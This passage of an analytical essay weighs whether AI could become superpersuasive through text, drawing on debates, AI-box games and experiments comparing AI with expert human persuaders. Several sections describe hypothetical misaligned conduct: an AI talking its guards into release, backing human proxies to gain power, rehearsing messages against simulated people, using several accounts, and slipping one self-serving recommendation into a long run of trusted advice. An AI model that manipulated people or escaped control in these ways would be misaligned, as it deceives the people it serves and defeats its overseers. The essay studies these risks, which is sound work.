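and it may seem that one of them must do the trick. It needn't. A pile of 10⁴⁰ keys can't open a door that has no lock, and nearly all of these strings are gibberish anyway. Caplan can't settle the matter by thinking of messages that would fail to move him either, since nobody could consider more than a minute fraction of the possibilities. The size of the pile leaves open whether any string would have the effect.

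The argument also leaves open whether anyone could find such a string. At a billion strings a second, going through them all would take about 3 × 10²³ years. The AI couldn't test them all on Caplan either, because he would stop reading long before the millionth, so it would need an accurate model of him to test them on. Researchers who know an artificial neural network's internal settings can do something similar, calculating small changes to an input that make the network give a chosen wrong answer, but nobody has that kind of access to a brain. A cruder model of how people respond might still help, and it could come from work with a harmless purpose. Wojtowicz points out that a model built to keep drugs from being toxic can also be run in reverse to make chemical weapons more potent, and argues that AI systems able to explain things well will generally be able to manipulate people too.

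Short messages can have large effects. The ten words "The hospital rang. Your son had an accident. Come now" from a spouse will get almost any parent out of a meeting, whether or not they are true. They work because the parent already loves the child and trusts the sender. A persuader's best hope with ten words is therefore to trigger a feeling or belief the reader already has, and most people have none that would lead them to the act Caplan describes.

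A long conversation gives a persuader feedback as well as more words. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion settings, and a burglar who learns nothing until it opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 turns are enough. People's replies are a little like the clicks. They show which arguments annoy them and which worries they keep returning to, so the persuader can build on what worked instead of starting again. Replies are less reliable than clicks, because people agree out of politeness or change their minds overnight. Even perfect feedback wouldn't help if no message could persuade the person.

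In the same interview, Caplan grants that longer exposure to words can have a large effect. He thinks it very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a heavily biased news source for a long time without picking up its views, even if they know about the bias. From informal polls of his Twitter followers, he also estimates that his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* persuaded people to have hundreds of children, and he wouldn't be surprised by a total of more than 1,000. Wiblin, who was expecting a baby, put the chance that the book had tipped his own decision at 10% or 20%. Many of these readers were presumably half-persuaded before they opened the book, and few would say it worked against their interests. Still, having a child is about as large a commitment as people make, and the book's only means of persuasion was text.

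Wiblin then raised a different worry, which he credited to Holden Karnofsky, an earlier guest on the podcast. Machines only as capable as smart humans could still overwhelm people, because software can be copied far faster than people can raise children. The copies could hold a great many conversations, even if there is a limit to what each one can achieve. Caplan was unmoved because he expects people to program the machines to serve human ends, a reason that doesn't depend on words being weak.

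### The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most specific claim about a ceiling in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They make "the same prediction" about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They quoted this claim again that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

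So they don't deny that AI could beat trained humans at changing opinions, or at persuading people to do things that are good for them. They also don't say that AI will fail to talk people into harmful acts. An AI as good as a professional fraudster would fit their prediction, but would be a serious problem if it could work on a million people at a time.

Their reasoning depends on "irreducible error", the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because events are partly random. They think machines win at chess mainly through speed, but that in many other areas people are already close to the irreducible error, so a faster or cleverer system has little left to gain. This adds to the noise argument the claim that humans are already near the limit. The concept suits forecasting better than persuasion, because a persuader is trying to change the outcome rather than predict it, and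 may have ways of doing so that nobody has tried.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety tests have neglected self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, quotes a passage in which they discuss a study that tested language models for dangerous abilities. In some of its persuasion tests, the participants had nothing to lose, since they only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could lose a £20 bonus by giving it to charity, but many people give to charity without any AI persuading them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such results don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade people to do dangerous things.

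Scott Alexander's reply took the prediction to be about human biology. He argued that evolution on the African savannah didn't select people for maximum forecasting ability, so it would be a strange coincidence if it had stopped exactly at the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that human ability, as they use the term, includes training and tools, even AI tools. They add that the irreducible error itself can fall as better polls become available. They argue that forecasting has a fairly simple structure, so a trained team with modest software can reach nearly the best possible accuracy.

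This answer addresses forecasting but not persuasion, where Alexander's objection is harder to dismiss. Evolution probably did select for persuasion, but only among humans competing to persuade other humans, which is no reason to expect the best persuaders to have reached the maximum. The answer also makes the prediction harder to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that comparing AI with "people using AI" credits the people with every improvement in AI. A fraudster who has a language model write all the messages may match the model working alone, but that doesn't make the victims any safer.

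The same post claims that both predictions are already failing. On forecasting, it reports that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were closing in on the best human forecasters. Matching trained people wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who say only that AI won't meaningfully outperform them. On persuasion, the post cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, out-argued humans in most one-to-one debates. That experiment measured changes in opinion, but the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests.

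The post also cites more relevant cases. People have linked chatbots to suicides, including those of a fourteen-year-old and of a Belgian man who had talked to one for weeks, and a chatbot may have encouraged a man in his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. If the chatbots did contribute, these cases show that long text conversations can help lead some people to terrible acts. But they include no comparison with trained humans, and human manipulators have also driven people to suicide and murder. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to compare how well AI and skilled human manipulators get people to harm themselves, which would be unethical.

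Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay and guide before the 2026 experiments in which AI beat human experts, so neither covers them. In the guide, they write that by September 2025 the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised, but that harm from chatbots that flatter their users, including what people call "AI psychosis", had surprised most observers. A chatbot can cause this second kind of harm by continually agreeing with someone, even if it is not a brilliant persuader.

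In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (September 2026), the social scientist Felix Simon does take account of recent experiments. He accepts that AI can persuade people in conversation, but calls this the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning. On those figures, AI cuts the cost per persuaded voter by between a quarter and about half, which is useful to a campaign but far from an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

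However, a shortage of attention does not limit how skilled a persuader can be, and it affects some persuaders much more than others. A political campaign has to pay to interrupt people. An assistant that someone consults every morning already has that person's attention, and an imprisoned AI has the attention of any guards who have to read what it writes.

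## The argument that text can persuade far better than any human does

People who expect superpersuasion often point out that a few cult leaders have talked followers into giving up their money and their families, so an AI that only matched them would already be dangerous. The blogger nostalgebraist accepted that an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult attracted even people who normally avoid cults.

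Scott Alexander answered that the burden of proof lies on anyone who thinks a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme level yet seen. He wrote that Socrates might have supposed nothing gets colder than about 40°F, because Athens rarely does. People needed careful experiments and theory to locate absolute zero, which is hundreds of degrees lower. Alexander has seen no comparable evidence of a limit on manipulation, so he assumes that the best manipulator known is not the best possible.

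He is probably right that the record isn't the exact limit, but this doesn't show how far away the limit is, and temperature is an example that favors his argument. The most sugar anyone has dissolved in a cup of hot tea is very close to the most that will dissolve, because after a certain point more stirring achieves nothing. Nostalgebraist could say that cults are similar, since the best leaders may already win over nearly everyone who is open to joining, and better technique may do nothing to the rest.

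It is hard to tell from human history whether persuasion has a ceiling near the level of the best human persuaders. Suppose persuasive talent follows a bell curve and 100 billion people have ever lived. The most talented of them would probably stand about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, and ten times as many people would raise that only to about 7.0. The record would therefore look like a ceiling whether or not there was one. An AI would not be another sample from the human population, so the human record is weak evidence about its limits.

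Alexander also denied that Hubbard holds the record. He suggested that Hubbard may only show how successful a leader can get before people stop calling the movement a cult. He ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany, above Hubbard, and Mohammed above Hitler. He called Mohammed a genius at creating movements, not an evil or manipulative man, and concluded that "the level above Mohammed is the one we should be worried about." In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), he treats persuasion as a skill like any other and Hitler as a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do.

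### Skill, or the right moment

This ranking is based on results, which depend on much besides persuasive skill. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler was its main speaker in both elections, but by 1932 Germany was deep in the Depression. The number of Muslims alive today is an even poorer measure of how persuasive Mohammed was in conversation. *Slightly super persuasion will do* points out that adult converts are hard to get and that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and adoption by states.

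Alexander also mentions people who hated Hitler, went to one of his speeches out of curiosity and came away pledging their lives to the Nazi cause. Such stories are good evidence that Hitler could win over some hostile listeners, but they don't show how often he did, because people who went home unimpressed had less to tell.

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that luck doesn't fully explain the success of leaders like Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon. It grants that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, but notes that he and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. A conscious, scheming desire for power on that scale is also rare in the general population but much more common among dictators, which the post takes as evidence that they were successfully steering towards a goal.

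That last inference is shaky. Lottery winners are more likely than the public to have bought a ticket, but that doesn't make winning a skill. Ambition may similarly give people a chance of becoming dictators, while luck decides which of them succeed. To show that skill matters, we would need to compare successful dictators with the many equally ambitious people who failed.

The post has a better argument, which works even if luck matters a great deal. An AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, and back many human proxies, shifting its help to whichever made progress. This would take patience and good advice, but the AI wouldn't have to be more persuasive than Lenin in any single conversation. The argument supports the idea that AI could gain power through people, but gives little support to the idea that it could persuade them far better than Hubbard did.

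### What an AI could add to the best human

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the claim that humans are near the limit of persuasion is so absurd that he hardly knows where to start. He admits that his attempts to argue the point have been highly unpersuasive. In his argument, he begins with a system that imitates the best human persuaders, then adds advantages no human has.

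Imitation comes first because it needs no new discovery; great persuaders have already shown what can be done. It also requires little understanding of the audience, since a trainee can use a tested sales pitch without knowing why it works. But written records preserve what great persuaders said far better than how each listener reacted, so an AI imitating them might repeat their lines at the wrong moments.

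Mowshowitz adds that an AI would have vast knowledge and wouldn't make stupid or emotional decisions. It could answer a question about pension rules as readily as one about St Augustine, and it wouldn't lose its temper after repeated insults. It doesn't need a detailed model of the person to do either.

Unlimited time to think is also a large advantage, and text makes it easier to use. A minute's pause would be strange in a face-to-face conversation but is normal in a chat, and in that minute an AI could draft and compare hundreds of replies. Comparing them helps only if the AI can tell which are more likely to persuade, which requires at least a rough model of the audience.

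The argument requires an AI that can read the signals a person gives off much better than any human can. Mowshowitz includes body language among these signals, but a text-only system can't see it. The system still has the person's choice of words, the questions they ignore and perhaps the time they take to reply. These can be ambiguous, since a reply of "fine" after ten minutes might mean that the person agrees grudgingly or just that they were busy.

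The most demanding item on the list is rehearsal against simulated people. Mowshowitz has in mind Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs use to play games such as Go. Applied to a conversation, it would go roughly like this:

1. The AI drafts several possible next messages.
2. For each one, a simulated version of the person replies, the AI answers, and the imagined conversation continues for some distance.
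3. The AI repeats this many times, spending more effort on the messages that have done well so far.
4. It sends the message with the best record, waits for the real reply and starts again from there.

A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* thought that an accurate simulation would turn persuasion into an optimisation problem, because the AI could try out arguments and keep the ones that work. Without such a simulation, the AI could work out which arguments suit which types of people.

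How much this gains depends on the simulation and on how much messages differ in the first place. Suppose the true effects of 1,000 possible messages are spread around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ percentage points. The simulation misjudges each message by an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the AI sends the message that did best in simulation, its expected true advantage over an average message is about

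$$3.24\times\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}},$$

where 3.24 is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of 1,000 draws lies on average. If τ is 5 points and the simulation is perfect, the advantage is 16 points. Errors as large as the real differences reduce it to 11 points, and errors four times as large to 4.

So even a poor simulation would help, provided its errors are random. Errors shared by all the simulated people are worse. If they are all more patient than real people, for example, the AI may choose a message that real people won't finish reading. And if τ is only half a point, because no message makes much difference to this person, even perfect rehearsal gains only 1.6 points. People who believe persuasion has a ceiling can therefore accept everything Mowshowitz says about computing power and still expect it to add little. They disagree with him about τ, which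 he doesn't estimate.

Some readers doubt that AI companies could train such a system. In the discussion of *The Three AI Pills*, a 2026 post by Mowshowitz, one reader said there had been no progress towards superpersuasion since about late 2024, despite rapid progress elsewhere. The reader argued that this was because nobody has a scalable way to measure how persuasive a reply is, so developers can't train models to be more persuasive. Others replied that models had already out-persuaded people paid to argue. Models have since out-persuaded experts too, in experiments that Clark reported in June 2026.

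The objection about training seems overstated for quick changes of opinion, which a developer can measure by asking people their views before and after a chat. It is more convincing for lasting trust or serious sacrifices, where feedback may take months and a real test may be unethical. If so, we should expect AI to get better at changing opinions well before it gets better at winning lasting trust or persuading people to make serious sacrifices.

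### How much of the case is about text

In the post itself, Mowshowitz complains that critics confuse the existence of an upper bound on persuasion with being close to it. He also thinks they make too much of context, which matters for human persuaders too but doesn't outweigh everything else, and he says a capable AI could arrange a favourable one. If persuasion needs a human presence, he argues, the AI can acquire that as well, and in the worst case it "gets an earpiece and tells a human what to do."

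So he rejects the idea that superpersuasion counts only if an AI can persuade everyone without preparation, in one attempt, using only text. This is reasonable if the question is how dangerous AI might be. But it also means that much of his case doesn't support the stronger claim about text alone, since an AI confined to a chat window would first have to persuade somebody to wear the earpiece.

In an exchange he quotes, Adrien Ecoffet asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion, within ten years and with existing construction technology. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said no. Mowshowitz said that a sufficiently persuasive one essentially could, though in doing so it would take over at least the government of California. Ball seems to be picturing a very good lobbyist who has to work within California's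 planning laws and politics, while Mowshowitz is picturing an AI that can change the minds of the people who maintain them.

Part of the disagreement is about what "superpersuasion" means. One reader of the post thought for a year and a half that it made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs, until a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception also count. The reader felt rather stupid for having pictured "normal talking but magically I agree with the AI".

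### One system with every style

Another reader replied that ordinary talking would be enough. Very effective salespeople, politicians and cult leaders sometimes have that seemingly magical effect. Each of them fails with most people, the reader argued, but most people are susceptible to someone. A system that combined all their abilities would therefore work on most people, even if it only did things that humans had done before. The reader called this combination the "convex hull" of human persuasion, a term from geometry for the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points.

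The argument is clever because it doesn't require a super-Hubbard. It addresses nostalgebraist's doubt about people who dislike cults, since an AI could offer them something other than a cult. But it depends heavily on whether different persuaders succeed with different people.

Imagine ten gifted persuaders, each of whom can win over 10% of the public. If they all succeed with the same gullible tenth, an AI with all ten styles still reaches only 10%. If no two of them succeed with the same person, it reaches everyone. If their successes are independent of one another, it reaches

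$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

The last two figures assume that the AI can find the right style for each person. If it gets one attempt and picks a style at random, its success rate is back to 10%. If it can try all ten in turn, but each failure makes the person warier and halves the chance that the next style works, the 65% falls to about 19%. Someone who has just turned down a warm spiritual adviser may be suspicious when the same account starts writing like an investment banker. An AI with several accounts could avoid this, as long as nobody connected them.

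The premise that most people are susceptible to someone is also weaker than it sounds. Followers often seek out their leaders, and may do so at a bad time in their lives, so words that once persuaded someone of something large might not work on them at another time. It also matters who is speaking. One reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* observed that the words that work probably differ depending on whether the speaker is a big, scary-looking man, a small child, or something people take to be an AI. An AI can pretend to be any of these in text, but it can't easily pretend to be someone a person has trusted for decades, such as a sister.

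### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky ran the best-known test of the claim about text. People kept suggesting to him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers sealed it in a computer and only talked to it. He thought the AI would talk them into releasing it. "It would make you want to let it out," says a character in the dialogue that opens his account of the test.

In an AI-box experiment, one person plays the confined AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by private text chat for at least two hours. Under the rules Yudkowsky published in 2002, the AI player can say anything within the game but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up, and may resist by any means, including just refusing. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Afterwards, neither may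 reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played the AI in two games in 2002, promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he failed. Both gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, for which people offered stakes in the thousands of dollars, such as $5,000 if he could get out. He first made sure they could afford to lose it. He won the first of the three, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

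He therefore won three of the five games. Both losses came in high-stakes games, but this is weak evidence that stakes matter, because if three wins fell at random among five games, both low-stakes games would be wins 30% of the time. Other people have since played with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports one win for the AI, and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* reports one loss. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI's success rate at about half.

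Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether what persuaded the gatekeepers would persuade anyone guarding a real AI. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the conversations secret because he thought people who read a transcript would say that they wouldn't have fallen for it. As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a reader of his account, suggested letting other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, to show how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was.

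The players also chose to take part. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* suggests that the gatekeepers may have been poor guards because they had thought a great deal about strange AI scenarios and were unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument. It favors people with a simple morality they don't examine much, or people trained not to yield, such as prison guards or spies. Yudkowsky did pick his first opponents partly because they were confident that no AI could persuade them, but confident people can still be easy to persuade.

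The same post compares the game to a real prison and expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours. Guards rarely let prisoners go, even prisoners cleverer than they are. One reader replied that most prisoners have little to offer, while the guard would almost certainly be caught. Another answered that a person who released a dangerous AI might be arrested too, and that the game obscures this risk because the AI player can simply declare that it won't happen. Prisoners do occasionally win over staff. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a New York prison with tools that an employee had smuggled in, though they had spent months persuading her in person.

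A real gatekeeper would also have more at stake than $10, and more ways to resist. A reader of the game the AI player lost said the natural response to a plausible argument was to think about it overnight and ask other clever people. The rules don't allow this. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. Yudkowsky suggested versions in which the AI has to convince a committee, but left others to try them.

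Some differences make the real guard's task harder. A gatekeeper in the game has to hold out for only two hours against another human, whereas a real guard might have to hold out against a superintelligence every working day for years. A bet can also make refusal easier in the game than in reality, because a gatekeeper who is convinced that release would be right in the story would still lose money by agreeing to it.

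The games show that text alone can sometimes persuade a person who has firmly resolved not to release an AI to release it. A human did this to at least two people who had said it couldn't happen. But two other people held out against the same persuader, and a guard in a real laboratory could consult colleagues, so the games are much weaker evidence that an AI could persuade any particular guard.

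### Winning without a debate

In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the broader claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players, even if it began as a "disembodied intelligence trapped in a computer". A reviewer in Lawfare objects that they don't settle whether a hostile AI would succeed. The chess comparison applies poorly to manipulation, whatever its merits for a conflict as a whole, because people outside an AI-box game can close the chat window.

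*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a kind of persuasion that people could not stop by closing the chat window. It argues that in most cases it will be completely in people's interest to believe what a capable AI tells them, so resisting manipulation depends on whether they notice when something is off and then bother to look into it. It rejects the common picture of AI persuasion as a salesman trying to talk someone into something.

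Suppose a factory manager's AI adviser has been right about 500 orders in a row. Checking each recommendation takes half a day, and a rival factory has stopped checking, which puts pressure on the manager to stop too. The adviser could then slip in one bad recommendation that serves its own purposes just by phrasing order 501 like the others, without Hubbard's charisma or a simulation of the manager's mind.

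A sceptic in a related discussion asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers couldn't. The question is fair, since rulers have always had advisers with their own aims. But rulers have usually had several advisers, who disagreed with one another and worked slowly enough for others to check them. Reliable AI helpers like those Barak and Edelman expect could give the factory manager the same protection.

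## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders in text

Early experiments on AI and human persuasion mostly compared the AI with whoever signed up. For example, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran the debate experiment cited in *AI is Not Normal Technology* with 900 people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. But superpersuasion requires beating the best human persuaders.

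Hackenburg and colleagues looked for more skilled human persuaders to compare with AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations in all, and registered their plans for each before collecting data. Three of the four concerned UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Each pair exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages, typically over 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the AI persuaders and instructed them to rely on facts and evidence.

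### Paying people to beat the AI

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

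The tournament winners were the top tenth or so of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policies everyone would argue about. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

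The random laypeople could earn an extra £10 by finishing in the top tenth. The other groups competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also received a bonus for each conversation, which averaged a little over £8 and would have been £15 for anyone who matched the AI.

All this selection, money and practice made surprisingly little difference. Champion debaters beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by more than that. The canvassers, who were paid more than four times as much per hour as the debaters, did slightly worse than the tournament winners. They presumably learned their skills by talking to people, and some of those skills may not help in text.

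An average could hide one or two exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments (some people took part in both) was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. These estimates may somewhat underestimate an exceptional persuader, because each debater held only about 18 conversations and the statistical method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average to account for luck. But the unadjusted scores lead to the same conclusion. Three of the 318 were above the AI's by a margin that would be unusual for one person taken alone, whereas luck would have produced about 16 such scores if every debater had been exactly as good as the AI.

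The AI's lead held on all ten issues and in nearly every subgroup, though it was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well. In the fourth experiment, it extended to small donations to charity. AI is therefore already superpersuasive at changing strangers' opinions on policy in a short typed conversation. The best humans are not close to the ceiling on this task, unless the ceiling is only a few points above them. But debating champions train to impress judges, and neither they nor the canvassers work as L. Ron Hubbard did, over months and with followers who had sought him out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a lead over persuaders who are strangers to the audience may not extend to those the audience already knows and trusts.

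### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

In their second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation.

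After eight hours of coaching, the human persuaders wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, though the gain from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The researchers now made the AI wait about 92 seconds and aim for 51 words.

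Models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If a share *p* of the conversations was complete and the AI's messages so far had averaged *M* words, the new target was

$$\frac{51-pM}{1-p}.$$

For example, if the messages in the first 40% of conversations had averaged 61 words, the target for the rest would have been about 44 words. The AI therefore matched the debaters' message length on average, but not message by message.

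At this pace the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The AI had been winning because it delivered more written content in the same time.

More specifically, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that throughput helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and only the rating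 for seeming human rose.

The experiment can't show that the AI's claims were what persuaded people, because the restriction changed several things at once. The restricted AI was slower, briefer and less informative, and it had less room to answer each objection or say something kind. Readers may also take a long, prompt answer as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. Researchers would have to vary speed, length and information separately to tell their effects apart, for example by testing one AI that replies instantly in 50 words and another that writes 300 words containing a single fact. The AI's instructions also make the effect of claims hard to separate from that of length, because an AI told to argue from facts will make more claims whenever it writes more.

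The debaters' figures don't fit well with the idea that making more claims is what persuades people. A gain of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made about three per conversation before coaching and four or five afterwards. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did. If persuasion rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of claims, from the uncoached debaters to the full-speed AI, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by nearly 2 points, which is at or just beyond the edge of the margin of error. The slowed AI and the debaters both wrote short messages at about the same pace, so the amount of text may matter more than the number of facts in it. Alternatively, the debaters may have made up for having fewer facts in some way that nobody measured.

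The interface also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste in prepared answers, which kept AI-written text out of the conversations, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared paragraphs would produce text much faster than these debaters did. In an email exchange, where a person can spend an evening on each answer, the AI's speed might matter very little.

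### Facts, true and false

An earlier set of experiments provides better evidence about the effect of using facts, because the researchers randomly assigned the style of argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that psychologists regard well, recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic, non-judgmental conversation, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

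Not all newer models behave this way. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the instruction about facts word for word in the first of two experiments on Americans' views of immigration and the minimum wage. Overall, asking for facts gave no advantage in either experiment. In the second, it raised the share of people who came round to the chatbot's side from 17 to 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but cut it from 20 to 11 for GPT-5.

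Chen and colleagues also used a model to score 4,790 conversations on their use of ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers changed opinions no more than the others. Opinions changed most when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as phone their representative, and least when it argued back. These are only correlations, and the causation may be reversed, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has just agreed with it and to argue with someone who hasn't.

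So the evidence that AI persuades through volume is fairly strong, but the evidence that the active ingredient is facts is mixed.

If facts are what persuade people, they don't have to be true. In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, less than the 89% for all claims, true or false. A plausible reason is that a wrong figure about pensions looks like a right one, and people in a paid 14-minute chat have little chance or reason to check it. In the terms used at the start, they can follow the message but can't test it against what they know.

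The 2025 experiments had similar results. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the more persuasive setups tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. A model probably runs out of accurate facts when it has to produce many on a narrow topic, such as 25 about bus subsidies.

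Making false claims doesn't in itself seem to make an AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up its evidence, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for real facts. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports that the psychologist Tom Stafford finds the 2026 results an encouraging sign that people are reasonable, because facts moved them. People who changed their minds after hearing true and relevant facts were reasoning well, and a persuader who relies on such facts isn't manipulating anyone. But false claims would presumably have moved the same people, and a persuader who knows that can use such claims to manipulate them.

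### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. This was about ten months after the conversation for most of those who had discussed policy, and about five months after it for those in the canvassers' experiment. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. About 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. The researchers had not registered this survey in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it.

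Most of the fading seems to happen early, and a small part of the change seems to last. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% every month, practically none of it would have been left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues.

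How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that talks to voters in the spring has wasted most of its money by the autumn. A fraudster only needs the victim to believe the story until the transfer goes through. An assistant that someone talks to every day can renew an opinion before it fades, as Barnes suggested, but the experiments didn't test this. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or even increase the effect.

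They also give several reasons why the results may not carry over to ordinary life. The conversations were in text, and humans may do better or worse when people can see or hear them. The only real action participants took was to give away part of £1. They received about £12 an hour for their attention, whereas most people don't choose to spend 15 minutes on dense arguments about the two-child benefit cap. An AI may also be unable to reach its targets if websites set stricter limits on who can message whom.

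The researchers doubt that knowing an argument came from an AI will protect people much against its influence, because labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive in an earlier experiment.

### Whether more capable models persuade more

None of these experiments involved a superintelligence, so their implications for one depend on whether models become more persuasive as they improve. The first large study of this question, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), suggested that gains in persuasiveness would soon stop. The researchers had 24 models write 720 short messages on American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns during training) was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about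 2.9 points. The best models at the time were barely more persuasive than some models a tenth of their size or smaller.

A logarithmic trend doesn't imply a ceiling, since each tenfold increase in model size adds the same amount of persuasiveness. But Hackenburg and colleagues expected an "imminent ceiling" for single messages. Larger models seemed to persuade more only because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the side they were assigned, and the best models already did this perfectly. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, is slightly more cautious and calls the best models "only slightly more persuasive" than much smaller ones.

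In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. So even if single messages had reached a limit, AI persuasion as a whole had not. A limit proposed for 14-minute chats might likewise not apply to other ways of using the models.

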